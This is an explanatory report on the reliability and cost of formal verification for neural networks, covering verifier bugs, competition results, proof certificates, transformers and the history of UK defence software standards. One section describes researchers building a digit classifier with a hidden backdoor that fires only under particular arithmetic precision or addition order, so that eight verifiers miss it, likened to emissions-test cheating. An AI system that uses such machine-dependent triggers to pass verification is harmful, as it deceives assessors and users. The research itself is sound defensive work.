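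A verifier could avoid the mistake by adding the numbers in whichever order gives the running network's most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard in general, and they show that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find it.

### A backdoor that depends on the machine

Szász and colleagues then used this weakness to build an attack. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added "detector" neurons, whose output depends on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of addition. When a detector's output changes, the network starts to give wrong answers. The machine running the network triggers the attack, so the attacker does not have to alter any images.

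With one of the precision detectors, the network read 98.11% of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another detector reacted to the order of addition. With that detector, the network running in PyTorch on a GPU read 0.11% correctly when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

The researchers ran eight verifiers on these networks, in ten configurations. Each verifier should have reported that the networks were not robust. All ten configurations caught the easiest of the three order-based backdoors, but six missed a harder one, and all ten missed both the hardest one and the precision backdoor. None of the eight computing environments the researchers tried triggered the hardest order-based backdoor, although some possible order of addition would.

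These were small networks that the researchers had designed to deceive, and an honest manufacturer is very unlikely to train such a detector by accident. In an ordinary network, rounding usually shifts the scores by tiny amounts, which matter only when two classes are almost tied. But a standard also has to deal with suppliers who have a reason to cheat. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during the tests. A supplier could use the same trick to get a network through verification.

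### Planting counterexamples to catch bugs

A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming mistake. Such mistakes are hard to notice when a verifier "proves" a property that no other verifier can settle, since nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou "proved" every property in a set about vision transformers, a type of image network, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

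Zhou and colleagues therefore built test problems whose answers they knew. They chose a random input and a box of permitted changes around it, then picked a point near a corner of the box to serve as the counterexample. They trained a network with two aims:

- It should give the wrong answer at the chosen point, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the point easier to find.
- It should give the right answer at every other point in the box that an attack algorithm could find. Each round of training used points from up to 300 recent rounds, since the network otherwise tended to forget earlier corrections.

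After training, they ran much stronger attacks and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks missed, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. They mixed in ordinary problems so that developers could not assume that every property was false. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly, which helps to explain why attacks missed them.

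Any "proved" on one of the 206 problems reveals a bug. Three of the four verifiers they tested gave such answers:

| Verifier | Where it gave false proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two networks with average pooling | A wrong assumption in the auto_LiRPA library |
| NeuralSAT | The same two networks | The same library |
| Marabou, 2023 version | One network with tanh activations and two vision transformers | Unknown; its developers suspect the link to an external solver |

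Average pooling replaces each small patch of an image with its average. The auto_LiRPA library assumed that the patches lay side by side without overlapping or leaving gaps. When they didn't, it computed wrong bounds without warning. On a network with nine hidden counterexamples, one setting of α,β-CROWN and one of NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Two other verifiers, PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou, gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the vision transformers.

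Because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library, the same bug could have affected both. An assessor who used one to check the other's result would have had only weak evidence that the result was correct, even if the two agreed.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list the errors each tool made in the main part of the 2026 competition. The last column below gives errors as a share of all answers that earned or lost points.

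| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Answers scored as correct | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 4.0% |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | 0.9% |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 0.6% |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | 0.4% |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | 0.06% |
| α,β-CROWN (winner) | 1 | 3,164 | 0.03% |

The other five tools had no errors. One of them, Vibecheck, came second. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI system, write it over two months.

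The table does not show how many proofs were false, because the organisers counted false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples. A false proof is much more dangerous than an invalid counterexample, because it can hide a real fault, whereas an invalid counterexample sends engineers looking for a fault that may not exist. Agate is an early version, and its developer says a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples contributed to its poor result. Agate did not get credit for a single counterexample, which is consistent with that explanation.

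The errors were also concentrated in a few sets of problems. NeuralSAT made 86 of its 94 errors, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on a set about classifying sentences. The winner's only error was on a set of SoundnessBench problems, which its own team had submitted. A low overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that a tool is reliable on an unfamiliar kind of network.

Some false proofs may also have escaped notice. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values, so it can miss a violation. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still scored 204 of them as correct. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while the winner proved only 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but Marabou had reported the same perfect result in 2023, and the organisers could not tell a breakthrough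 from a bug unless another tool found a counterexample.

### A new rule for near misses

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Suppose a network's output y must never be negative. A tool reports an input for which it calculated y = −0.00001, but the organisers get y = 0.00005 when they run the network on the same input. The tool may have found a real violation that disappears on the organisers' computer, or there may never have been one.

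In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the property within a fixed tolerance. A property could therefore be true as written but false once the tolerance was added, so one tool could prove it while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct.

Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample is valid and any tool that answered "proved" loses points. If the output breaks the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, as in the example, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools because of it.

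Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. Their reference software also rounds, so another machine might give the opposite result in a borderline case. Engineers can avoid most such disputes by proving a slightly stronger property, such as that y is always at least 0.001, if the margin exceeds any rounding error on the product's hardware.

### Proofs that another program can check

A proof certificate protects against bugs in the verifier. In the worked example y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), where x lies between 0 and 1, a verifier can prove that y is never negative by splitting on the second neuron. When that neuron is off, y equals x, so a violation would need −x > 0. Adding this to x ≥ 0 gives 0 > 0, which is impossible. When the neuron is on, y equals 0.5, so a violation would need 0.5 < 0.

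The certificate records the two cases and, for each one, which inequalities to add and what to multiply them by. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, does the sums and checks that each case ends in a contradiction. It doesn't have to search for the proof. Programs that solve logic problems already produce certificates of this kind. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), each step in some of these programs' proof formats lists the earlier steps that justify it, which keeps the checker small enough to be formally verified itself.

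*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a verifier that produces certificates a checker could process using exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier's solver would no longer matter. The time to check each certificate would grow only in proportion to the size of the constraints and the length of the numbers.

The number of cases a proof must cover is a bigger obstacle. A version of Marabou already produces proofs, but *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that their size depends on how many times the tool splits the problem into cases, and the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Storing a proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents ways to shrink proofs by removing irrelevant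 steps. Most verifiers do not produce certificates at all, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a longer-term goal.

Certificates also leave the other gaps open. *Proof Minimization* acknowledges that verifiers still assume an ideal mathematical version of the network. The checker must also interpret the network file independently. If it had used auto_LiRPA's interpretation of the pooling layers, it could have accepted a valid proof about the wrong network.

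### Verifying the certifier

Another remedy is to prove that the certifying program itself is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. As with LipNeXt, the guarantee depends on upper limits on how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes. The certifier computes these limits.

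They modelled it on an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues, and in the process they found three flaws in that program:

- **Rescaled weights.** Halving all the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves a network's behaviour essentially unchanged. After enough repetitions, however, the old certifier computed limits that were far too small. It reported that a network was both correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test digits. Tobler and colleagues found small changes that altered the network's answer for 8,682 of the digits it had certified.
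- **Ties.** The certifier accepted any answer in which all the scores were equal, at any distance, although the slightest change could break the tie. An attacker who knew the network's weights could search for inputs that produced such ties.
- **Rounding.** For networks with very tiny weights, the computed limit came out as zero, as if no change to the input could ever affect the scores.

The older program's method was also unsafe by design. It estimated how much each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. It started from a random direction and improved the estimate step by step. These estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early makes the network look more robust than it is. Tobler and colleagues used a method that approaches the value from above.

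This extra care barely reduced the share of answers that could be certified. On one digit-reading network, the verified certifier certified 95.74% of the test answers at a distance of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the older one. After computing the limits, it took about 8 milliseconds per answer.

The certifier handles only simple networks with fully connected layers, ReLU activations and no added constants. It needed hours to compute tight limits for a network that classifies small colour photographs. Its proof of correctness takes a few mathematical facts as given and treats the network as a function of real numbers. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, but a product would normally compute the network's scores in floating point before passing them on, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

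### Making the running network predictable

Engineers can close the rounding gap by changing the network instead of the verifier. A *quantized* network stores its numbers with only a few digits, often as integers. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total stays within the range the chip can hold. Szász and colleagues mention this kind of arithmetic as a promising route to proofs that hold for the running network, because its rounding error has a known limit, but they did not test it.

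Quantizing a network rounds its weights, so a proof about the original network may not hold for the quantized one. Engineers have to verify the quantized network itself or prove a limit on how far its outputs can differ from the original's.

Alternatively, a manufacturer can keep floating-point numbers but fix the order of every sum, the precision and the rounding rules, and use a verifier that follows the same steps. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation would then be sound for the running network. The manufacturer would have to give up some of the speed that comes from letting the hardware choose the order, and repeat the verification whenever a new chip or library changed the arithmetic.

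### Accepting "proved" as evidence

An occasional wrong verdict reduces the average value of a proof only slightly if the manufacturer is honest and the tool is well tested. The danger is greater if a manufacturer can choose which verdict to submit. Suppose a property is false, and each of five verifiers independently has a 3% chance of wrongly "proving" it. A manufacturer who ran all five and submitted only a favourable verdict would have about a 14% chance of passing (1 − 0.97⁵). A standard that accepts verdicts therefore needs to require manufacturers to disclose every tool they ran and every verdict, including "violated" and "unknown".

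An assessor also needs to know the exact version of the tool. A "proved" result from α,β-CROWN for a network with average pooling may be worthless if it predates the repair of auto_LiRPA. Before accepting a tool's results, the assessor can test it on problems with hidden counterexamples, preferably keeping some of the problems secret and using networks like the one in the product. A second verifier adds more confidence if it shares no important code with the first.

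The evidence has to identify the network file, the arithmetic and the hardware that it covers. If a manufacturer verifies a network in 64-bit arithmetic and then installs a compressed 8-bit version in a car, the assessor needs either a new proof for the 8-bit version or a proven limit on how far its outputs can differ from those of the original.

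## What verification costs and which networks it can handle

A manufacturer that needs a new proof for every version of a network pays for computing time and engineers' work each time, and it may also have to accept a less accurate network. The expense and the loss of accuracy both depend heavily on the kind of network.

### Why the problem is hard

A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The search for a counterexample is in NP because checking one takes only a single run of the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Nobody knows an algorithm that quickly solves every case of an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

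Katz and colleagues proved that verification is this hard by translating logic puzzles into networks. In these puzzles, each variable is either true (1) or false (0), and each condition names three of them, such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false". The task is to find values that meet every condition. One neuron can represent this condition:

ReLU(c − a − b).

This neuron outputs 1 when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the only combination that breaks the condition, and 0 otherwise. If the network adds up one such neuron for each condition, its output is 0 exactly when the values solve the puzzle. A verifier that can always determine whether the output stays above 0 can therefore solve any puzzle of this kind. A network's inputs can also be fractions, so the translation needs two more neurons for each variable x. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in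 between, so the property can use it to exclude fractions.

The 2026 competition included 100 networks built in this way, with up to 100 variables each. A puzzle with 100 variables has 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools still solved all 100 problems, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per problem. NP-completeness describes how hard the worst cases are, and a good algorithm can often rule out most combinations without trying them.

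The result also applies only to complete verifiers. A sound verifier that may return "unknown" can run quickly on any network. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the leading tools are usually incomplete so that they can handle large networks.

Verification can take much longer as the number of inputs grows. A network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a small number d of inputs divides the input space into at most roughly n^d regions, and within each region its output follows a single linear formula. A simple algorithm can go through the regions one by one. With 1,000 neurons, there are up to about a million regions for two inputs and 10^15 for five. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if a widely believed conjecture is true, no algorithm can do essentially better in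 the worst case for several basic questions, including how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. This helps to explain why LipNeXt networks are designed to have a limit on this rate that is known in advance.

### Which networks the tools can handle

In the main part of the 2026 competition, thirteen tools competed on 3,373 checks in 24 sets. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets the year before. Each tool in 2026 ran on one rented machine with at most one graphics processor. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 checks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 92%, and PyRAT, in third place, 79%.

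Progress since 2017 is clearest for the aircraft networks. PyRAT proved the first property for all 45 of them in just over a minute of total running time, while Reluplex took days on older hardware.

The winner's results on other networks varied widely:

| Task of the networks | Parameters | Inputs | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
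| Database lookups and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 of 194 |
| Predicting when aircraft parts will wear out | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Classifying small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Classifying small pictures with vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

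The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved all 18 of the VGG-16 properties. Some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change, which makes them much easier to prove.

These percentages don't predict how often a manufacturer would succeed. Some sets left out the checks that a basic method could prove, which made those sets harder. But the problems had to fit within the competition's time limits, tool developers voted on which sets to include in the main part, and most teams could tune their tools to the problems.

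Memory can be a tighter limit than time. CROWN expresses each bound on a neuron as a formula with one coefficient for each earlier value the neuron depends on. A layer of 10,000 neurons that depends on 100,000 earlier values needs a billion coefficients, or 4 gigabytes, for the lower bounds alone. The usual software has to keep them all on one graphics processor, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted techniques for training large models to divide them among several.

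### The price in accuracy

Engineers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. In *certified training*, the training algorithm computes bounds on the network's outputs and penalises weights for which the bounds are too loose to prove robustness. This limits how closely the network can fit its training examples.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, used this method to train six image classifiers, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. An ε of 2/255 allows each colour value in a picture to change by up to two of its 255 brightness steps.

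| Pictures and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

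Networks trained only for accuracy classify well over 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Certified training lowers this ordinary accuracy to 83.54%, or to 57.19% at the larger distance. The difference between ordinary and certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly but without a proof of robustness.

If a standard required proofs at 8/255 for a task like this one, a manufacturer would have to sell a network that gets 43% of ordinary pictures wrong, and could prove robustness for only about a third of all ordinary pictures. The loss of performance may be much smaller for a network with a few physical inputs. When Julian and Kochenderfer retrained their collision-avoidance networks to make a safety proof succeed, the drawback was more frequent alerts.

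Timeouts can also make a better network look worse. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but more than twice as many timeouts. If every picture that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. An assessor who counts only completed proofs would therefore prefer the standard network without knowing whether it is more robust.

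Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, these timeouts used about 832 hours, or 35 days on a single machine. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen selected 60 checks from the full range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. The winner settled 38 of the 60. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a growing bottleneck for this kind of network.

### Transformers and language models

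Modern language models use a design called the transformer, whose central operation, *attention*, is difficult to bound. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. In attention, the network also computes some of the weights from the input, so it multiplies uncertain quantities by each other. If u and v each lie in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts their product in [−1, 1]. But if u and v are always equal, their product is a square and must lie in [0, 1]. A verifier that doesn't track such relationships produces bounds that are too loose.

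This is why even tiny vision transformers are hard to verify. The ones in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one to make verification easier. These models classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

One set in the competition does involve language, but its proofs don't cover the language model. The language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an *embedding*. A separate network with about 4,000 parameters then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Each property requires this small network to give the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains the embeddings of several rewordings of a sentence. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 checks, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof covers every point in the box,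 but it doesn't show that the language model will place a new rewording of the sentence inside it.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a complete language model, the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. They let every number in the embeddings vary by up to 0.001 or 0.002 and asked whether the model would still predict the same next token. They believe nobody had reported such a result for a model of this size before.

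The permitted changes are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Swapping one token for its closest neighbour would take a change about 14 to 33 times as large, so the result doesn't cover any actual change to the text. It also isn't formal verification in the strict sense, because beyond the first layer Zhang and colleagues estimated the error of their approximation by sampling and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is encouraging but not a proof.

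Zhang and colleagues obtained full proofs about the inner workings of the model's first layer. Earlier researchers had concluded that two of the layer's attention heads, units that pick out related tokens, detect repeated names. With changes of up to 0.0005, Zhang's team could prove that one head kept its focus on the same token in all 60 test sentences, but they could prove this for the other head in only one. Such results may help researchers who study how models work, but they provide little evidence about whether a model's answers are safe.

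Computing time rises quickly with model size. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes. The method proved that attention was stable in 41.1% of cases, while a search for counterexamples found none in 90.9%, leaving about half of all cases unresolved. Some current language models have a trillion parameters, about 8,000 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. The developers of NeuralSAT are also working on methods for larger models in the GPT-2 family, in a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, that Ladner and colleagues cite.

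Faster tools would solve only part of the problem. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that solvers and bound propagation have so far worked only on small networks, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Hu and colleagues have already certified image classifiers of that size, which they designed to be certifiable. But researchers have no mathematical description of which changes to a text preserve its meaning, so they cannot state the property they would most like to prove about language models. A standard that required a proof for every neural network would therefore have to exclude language models from the market or accept proofs that establish almost nothing about their behaviour.

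### What AI changes

Verifiers take skill to use. To measure how much, Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which looks for a counterexample and then tries standard bound propagation without splitting the problem. It settled 46% of the checks but produced only 544 proofs, to the winner's 1,982. A company without specialists might get results closer to SuperSimple's. The winner also needs a paid commercial solver for certain problems, and PyRAT, another of the stronger tools, is closed source.

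AI is reducing the labour needed to build these tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had Claude Code write Vibecheck, which settled 3,108 checks. They were also on the team for nnenum, a tool Bak first published years earlier, which settled 1,378. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because nnenum does not use a graphics processor and entered only about half of the sets. Bak is also one of the field's leading experts and a co-organiser of the competition, so Vibecheck shows what AI can do under expert direction. A manufacturer's engineers may not get as far on their own.

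Even with better tools, some networks may be impractical to verify. A counterexample is always a short proof that a property is false, but computer scientists expect that for some networks even the shortest proof that a property is true would be too long to write down. An AI system that is very good at mathematics could find proofs that people have missed, but it could not produce a short proof where none exists.

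AI systems also write proofs about ordinary software. Claude, for example, has written proofs for 123 open-source libraries. This success may not soon carry over to neural networks, because the two tasks differ. When programmers write a function that sorts a list, they know the purpose of each step, so a proof can follow their reasoning: after the first pass the largest item is at the end, after the second pass the two largest are, and so on. In a neural network, a training algorithm sets the weights and nobody has stated what each neuron is for, so a verifier usually has to work through bounds and cases instead.

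The program that runs a network is short and does little more than multiply, add and apply activation functions. An AI system could prove that this program does its arithmetic correctly. But the proof would hold equally for a network that brakes for pedestrians and one that doesn't, because the same program could run both and they differ only in their weights.

Neural networks also take more work to reverify after a change than conventional software does. When a programmer corrects one function, most of the proofs about the rest of the software usually still hold. Retraining a network can alter every weight, and the old proofs then don't cover the new network.

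### A dosing network with two kinds of proof

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) combines proofs about ordinary mathematics with proofs about a neural network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network's five inputs are the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 neurons, and outputs the next dose. The patient takes a dose every 12 hours.

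Sirman and colleagues wanted to prove that the drug concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts. A network verifier cannot do this alone, because the concentration follows a curve over time and depends on every earlier dose. They therefore looked for a property of a single dose that would guarantee long-term safety.

In their model, the body absorbs the drug at a rate k_a and eliminates it at a rate k_e, and the drug spreads through a volume V. A single dose has its greatest effect after a time

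t* = ln(k_a/k_e) / (k_a − k_e),

when each unit of the dose has raised the concentration by

m = e^(−k_e t*) / V.

Let c be the concentration when a dose is due, f(c) the dose that the network chooses and L the safe limit. The property is

for all c from 0 to L, c + m f(c) ≤ L.

With invented values of k_a = 1 and k_e = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, m is about 0.0155 milligrams per litre for each milligram of drug. If the limit is 20 milligrams per litre and the patient is already at 12, the network may give at most about 517 milligrams.

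For any particular patient, m is a fixed number, so the property involves only multiplication by constants, addition and comparison, which the verifier Marabou can check. The long-term argument is ordinary mathematics, which the researchers wrote in Rocq, a program that checks each step of a proof. By the time a new dose is due, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so what remains of it can only decline. The new dose adds at most m f(c), which keeps the total within the limit until the next dose. The same argument applies to each later dose, so the proof covers any number of doses. AI systems that are good at writing proofs could help most with this long-term argument.

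The guarantee depends on a simplified model that treats the body as a single container and assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals usually give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip. The Rocq proof assumes that Marabou's answer is correct, without a certificate, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the whole result. The property prevents only overdoses, so a network that always recommended almost no drug would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them, because they wanted to demonstrate the method.

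They say that finding such a property and proving it sufficient takes significant time, though they give no figure. They expect this to limit the method's appeal to industry, except for products with a safety-critical property that must be verified. Their network has only about 9,000 parameters, but most of the work they describe went into the model of the body and the argument about repeated doses, which could be reused for a larger network with the same inputs and output.

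## What happened when earlier standards required proofs

In the 1990s, the UK Ministry of Defence required suppliers of safety-critical software to prove that their programs met a formal specification. Its standard, Def Stan 00-55, covered conventional code written by programmers, but it is the closest precedent for a requirement to verify neural networks. The ministry replaced it after 14 years with a different kind of standard.

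### The rise and withdrawal of Def Stan 00-55

Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, traces the standard to work inside the ministry in the early 1980s. In April 1989, an MP asked whether formal methods would be compulsory, and a minister replied that consultation would settle to what extent, according to the parliamentary record in Hansard (1989). The ministry issued a draft the next month. Jones and Thomas (2020), in *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, report that the draft required suppliers to formally specify and verify safety-critical software, and that several defence companies tried to get it withdrawn.

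Suppliers objected that existing technology could not deliver this level of formality. In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully*, Amey (2004) recalls industry representatives at the launch event queuing up to say that the standard wouldn't work and shouldn't be tried, without suggesting another way to improve software. Amey was not a neutral witness, because he worked for Praxis, a company that used formal methods and sold tools for them.

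The ministry issued the interim standard anyway, on 5 April 1991. According to Chapman's *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, suppliers had to write a formal specification, prove properties of both the specification and the code, and have an independent team check the work. They also had to analyse the program's information flow, running time and memory use. The standard required testing and hazard analysis as well as proof. Even the testing rules were ambitious. Ould's *Testing* (1991) compared them with what was then possible and challenged tool developers to improve matters.

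A full version replaced the interim one on 1 August 1997. It covered all "safety-related" software, a wider class than "safety-critical", but its requirements depended on the software's safety integrity level. According to *Software Development and Verification to UK Defence Standard 00-56 with Formal Methods*, a page by the tool vendor Escher Technologies, the standard required formal specification only at the two highest of the four levels. It required semantic analysis, which works out mathematically what the code does, only at the highest level.

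The ministry then changed its approach. In January 2005, it released a new edition of a companion standard, Def Stan 00-56, described in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005). The new edition required each supplier to justify its system in a safety case, an explicit argument based on "compelling evidence", but did not prescribe methods. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (Jolliffe, 2014) records that the ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005. The ministry kept the old standard only for maintaining equipment already in service.

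Hamilton says the new approach gave suppliers more flexibility, especially when they used commercial off-the-shelf components. For example, a company that buys an operating system usually can't produce a formal specification of it or proofs about its code. This was a reason to stop requiring proofs for every system, but it didn't imply that suppliers' earlier proofs were bad.

The new freedom caused difficulties. The ministry had expected 00-56 to provide guidance on developing and buying safety-related software, but Jolliffe writes that this "proved elusive" despite several attempts. 00-55 remained one of the most downloaded defence standards. The ministry wanted more clarity and consistency in its purchasing, so it brought 00-55 back in December 2014 under a new title that covered programmable electronics as well as software. Jones and Thomas report that the revived standard recommended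 civil standards such as DO-178 for aircraft software and IEC 61508. Neither makes formal methods compulsory.

Safety cases can also create false assurance. In 2006, a fuel leak started a fire on a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled that the ministry had outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–5 and received "a large amount of paper". The case had missed the danger of fuel reaching pipes at 400 degrees. The accident did not involve software, but it shows that replacing compulsory proofs with a compulsory argument does not guarantee careful work.

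### The first project to finish under the standard

The best evidence on what 00-55 achieved comes from SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for a helicopter to take off or land. The ministry made the interim standard compulsory for this project, and Praxis wrote the software. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, describes the work, which took 19 person-years in total.

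The team started from more than 4,000 written requirements. They turned the software requirements into a specification of about 300 pages in Z, a mathematical notation, and wrote most of the code in SPARK, a restricted version of the programming language Ada that makes programs easier to analyse. About 150 proofs covered the specification and design, checking, for instance, that two rules never required contradictory actions. Another 9,000 or so small proofs covered the code, and a tool completed about three-quarters of these automatically. The proofs took 7% of the total effort, or about 16 months of one person's work.

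The specification proofs were the most productive. They uncovered 50 faults in a document that two teams had already formally reviewed. Engineers writing test cases from the same document found four faults over the same period, with similar effort. King and colleagues think the proofs found more because proving something about a specification requires a deeper understanding of it than reviewing it does. Some of the faults found this way would not have prevented the proof from succeeding.

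Proofs about the code found fewer faults, mostly rare conditions that could have crashed the program. In a more serious case, a failed proof revealed a sequence of events that broke a safety rule, and a developer reproduced it on the test equipment by pressing a few buttons. Testing found faults in two critical calculations that the SPARK tools could not check because their model of arithmetic did not handle rounding precisely enough. The team also missed some problems outside the specification. Amey mentions that nobody could express in Z the requirement that the system keep working while someone replaced circuit boards.

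Specification proof found the most faults per day of effort, followed by testing of the whole system. Code proof found more faults per day than unit testing, even though much of the unit testing had come earlier and removed the easier faults. King and colleagues caution that the project was not an experiment, that 330 faults are too few to be conclusive, and that they had not analysed how severe the faults were. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis.

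The customer reviewed none of the proofs. An independent team within Praxis checked a sample of the specification proofs and found only typographical errors. Under such a mandate, suppliers therefore need an independent check of their proofs, or the buyer has to acquire the expertise to check them.

### Other projects and rival explanations

SHOLIS was one of several projects on which engineers used similar methods under different rules:

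| Project | Rule or reason for using formal methods | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| CDIS, displays for air traffic controllers (1992) | Praxis chose them when bidding | 0.75 faults per 1,000 lines, almost ten times better than comparable systems |
| SHOLIS | Def Stan 00-55 | No errors reported in sea trials and early use |
| Mission computer of the C-130J transport aircraft | The Royal Air Force required static analysis | 80% saving on the budget for one costly type of testing |
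| MULTOS CA, which issues certificates for smart cards | Top level of a security standard | 0.04 faults per 1,000 lines |

Amey and Chapman, who reported these results, both worked for Praxis. The results show that formal methods can work well with or without a mandate, but they come from successful projects by skilled teams, and nobody built the same systems by ordinary methods for comparison.

The C-130J shows how hard it is to isolate the cause of a saving. Its maker, Lockheed, wrote about 80% of the core software in SPARK. The 80% saving was on testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Chapman also credits Lockheed's mature processes, precise written requirements and ability to generate test cases from them. At that stage, the engineers had used only SPARK's basic data-flow checks and had proved nothing about the program's behaviour.

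Analysts at Lloyd's Register later examined the aircraft's most critical software. In the mailing-list discussion *Thorough Test Suite?*, one of their team leaders reported 4 anomalies per 1,000 lines in the SPARK program and 500 in the worst program written in C. He added that most of the software had not been through the full verification process for civil aircraft, and he disputed a published article that used these figures to draw conclusions about that process. The worst program's code did not match its design, and its design did not match its requirements, so the choice of language explains only part of the difference.

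Chapman also describes a failure. A team building a control system at the highest integrity level chose SPARK to satisfy the regulations, but generated its code with another tool and planned to convert it to SPARK after testing. The generated code broke SPARK's rules. Progress slowed, the system did not meet its requirements, and the developers had to reconsider the whole project.

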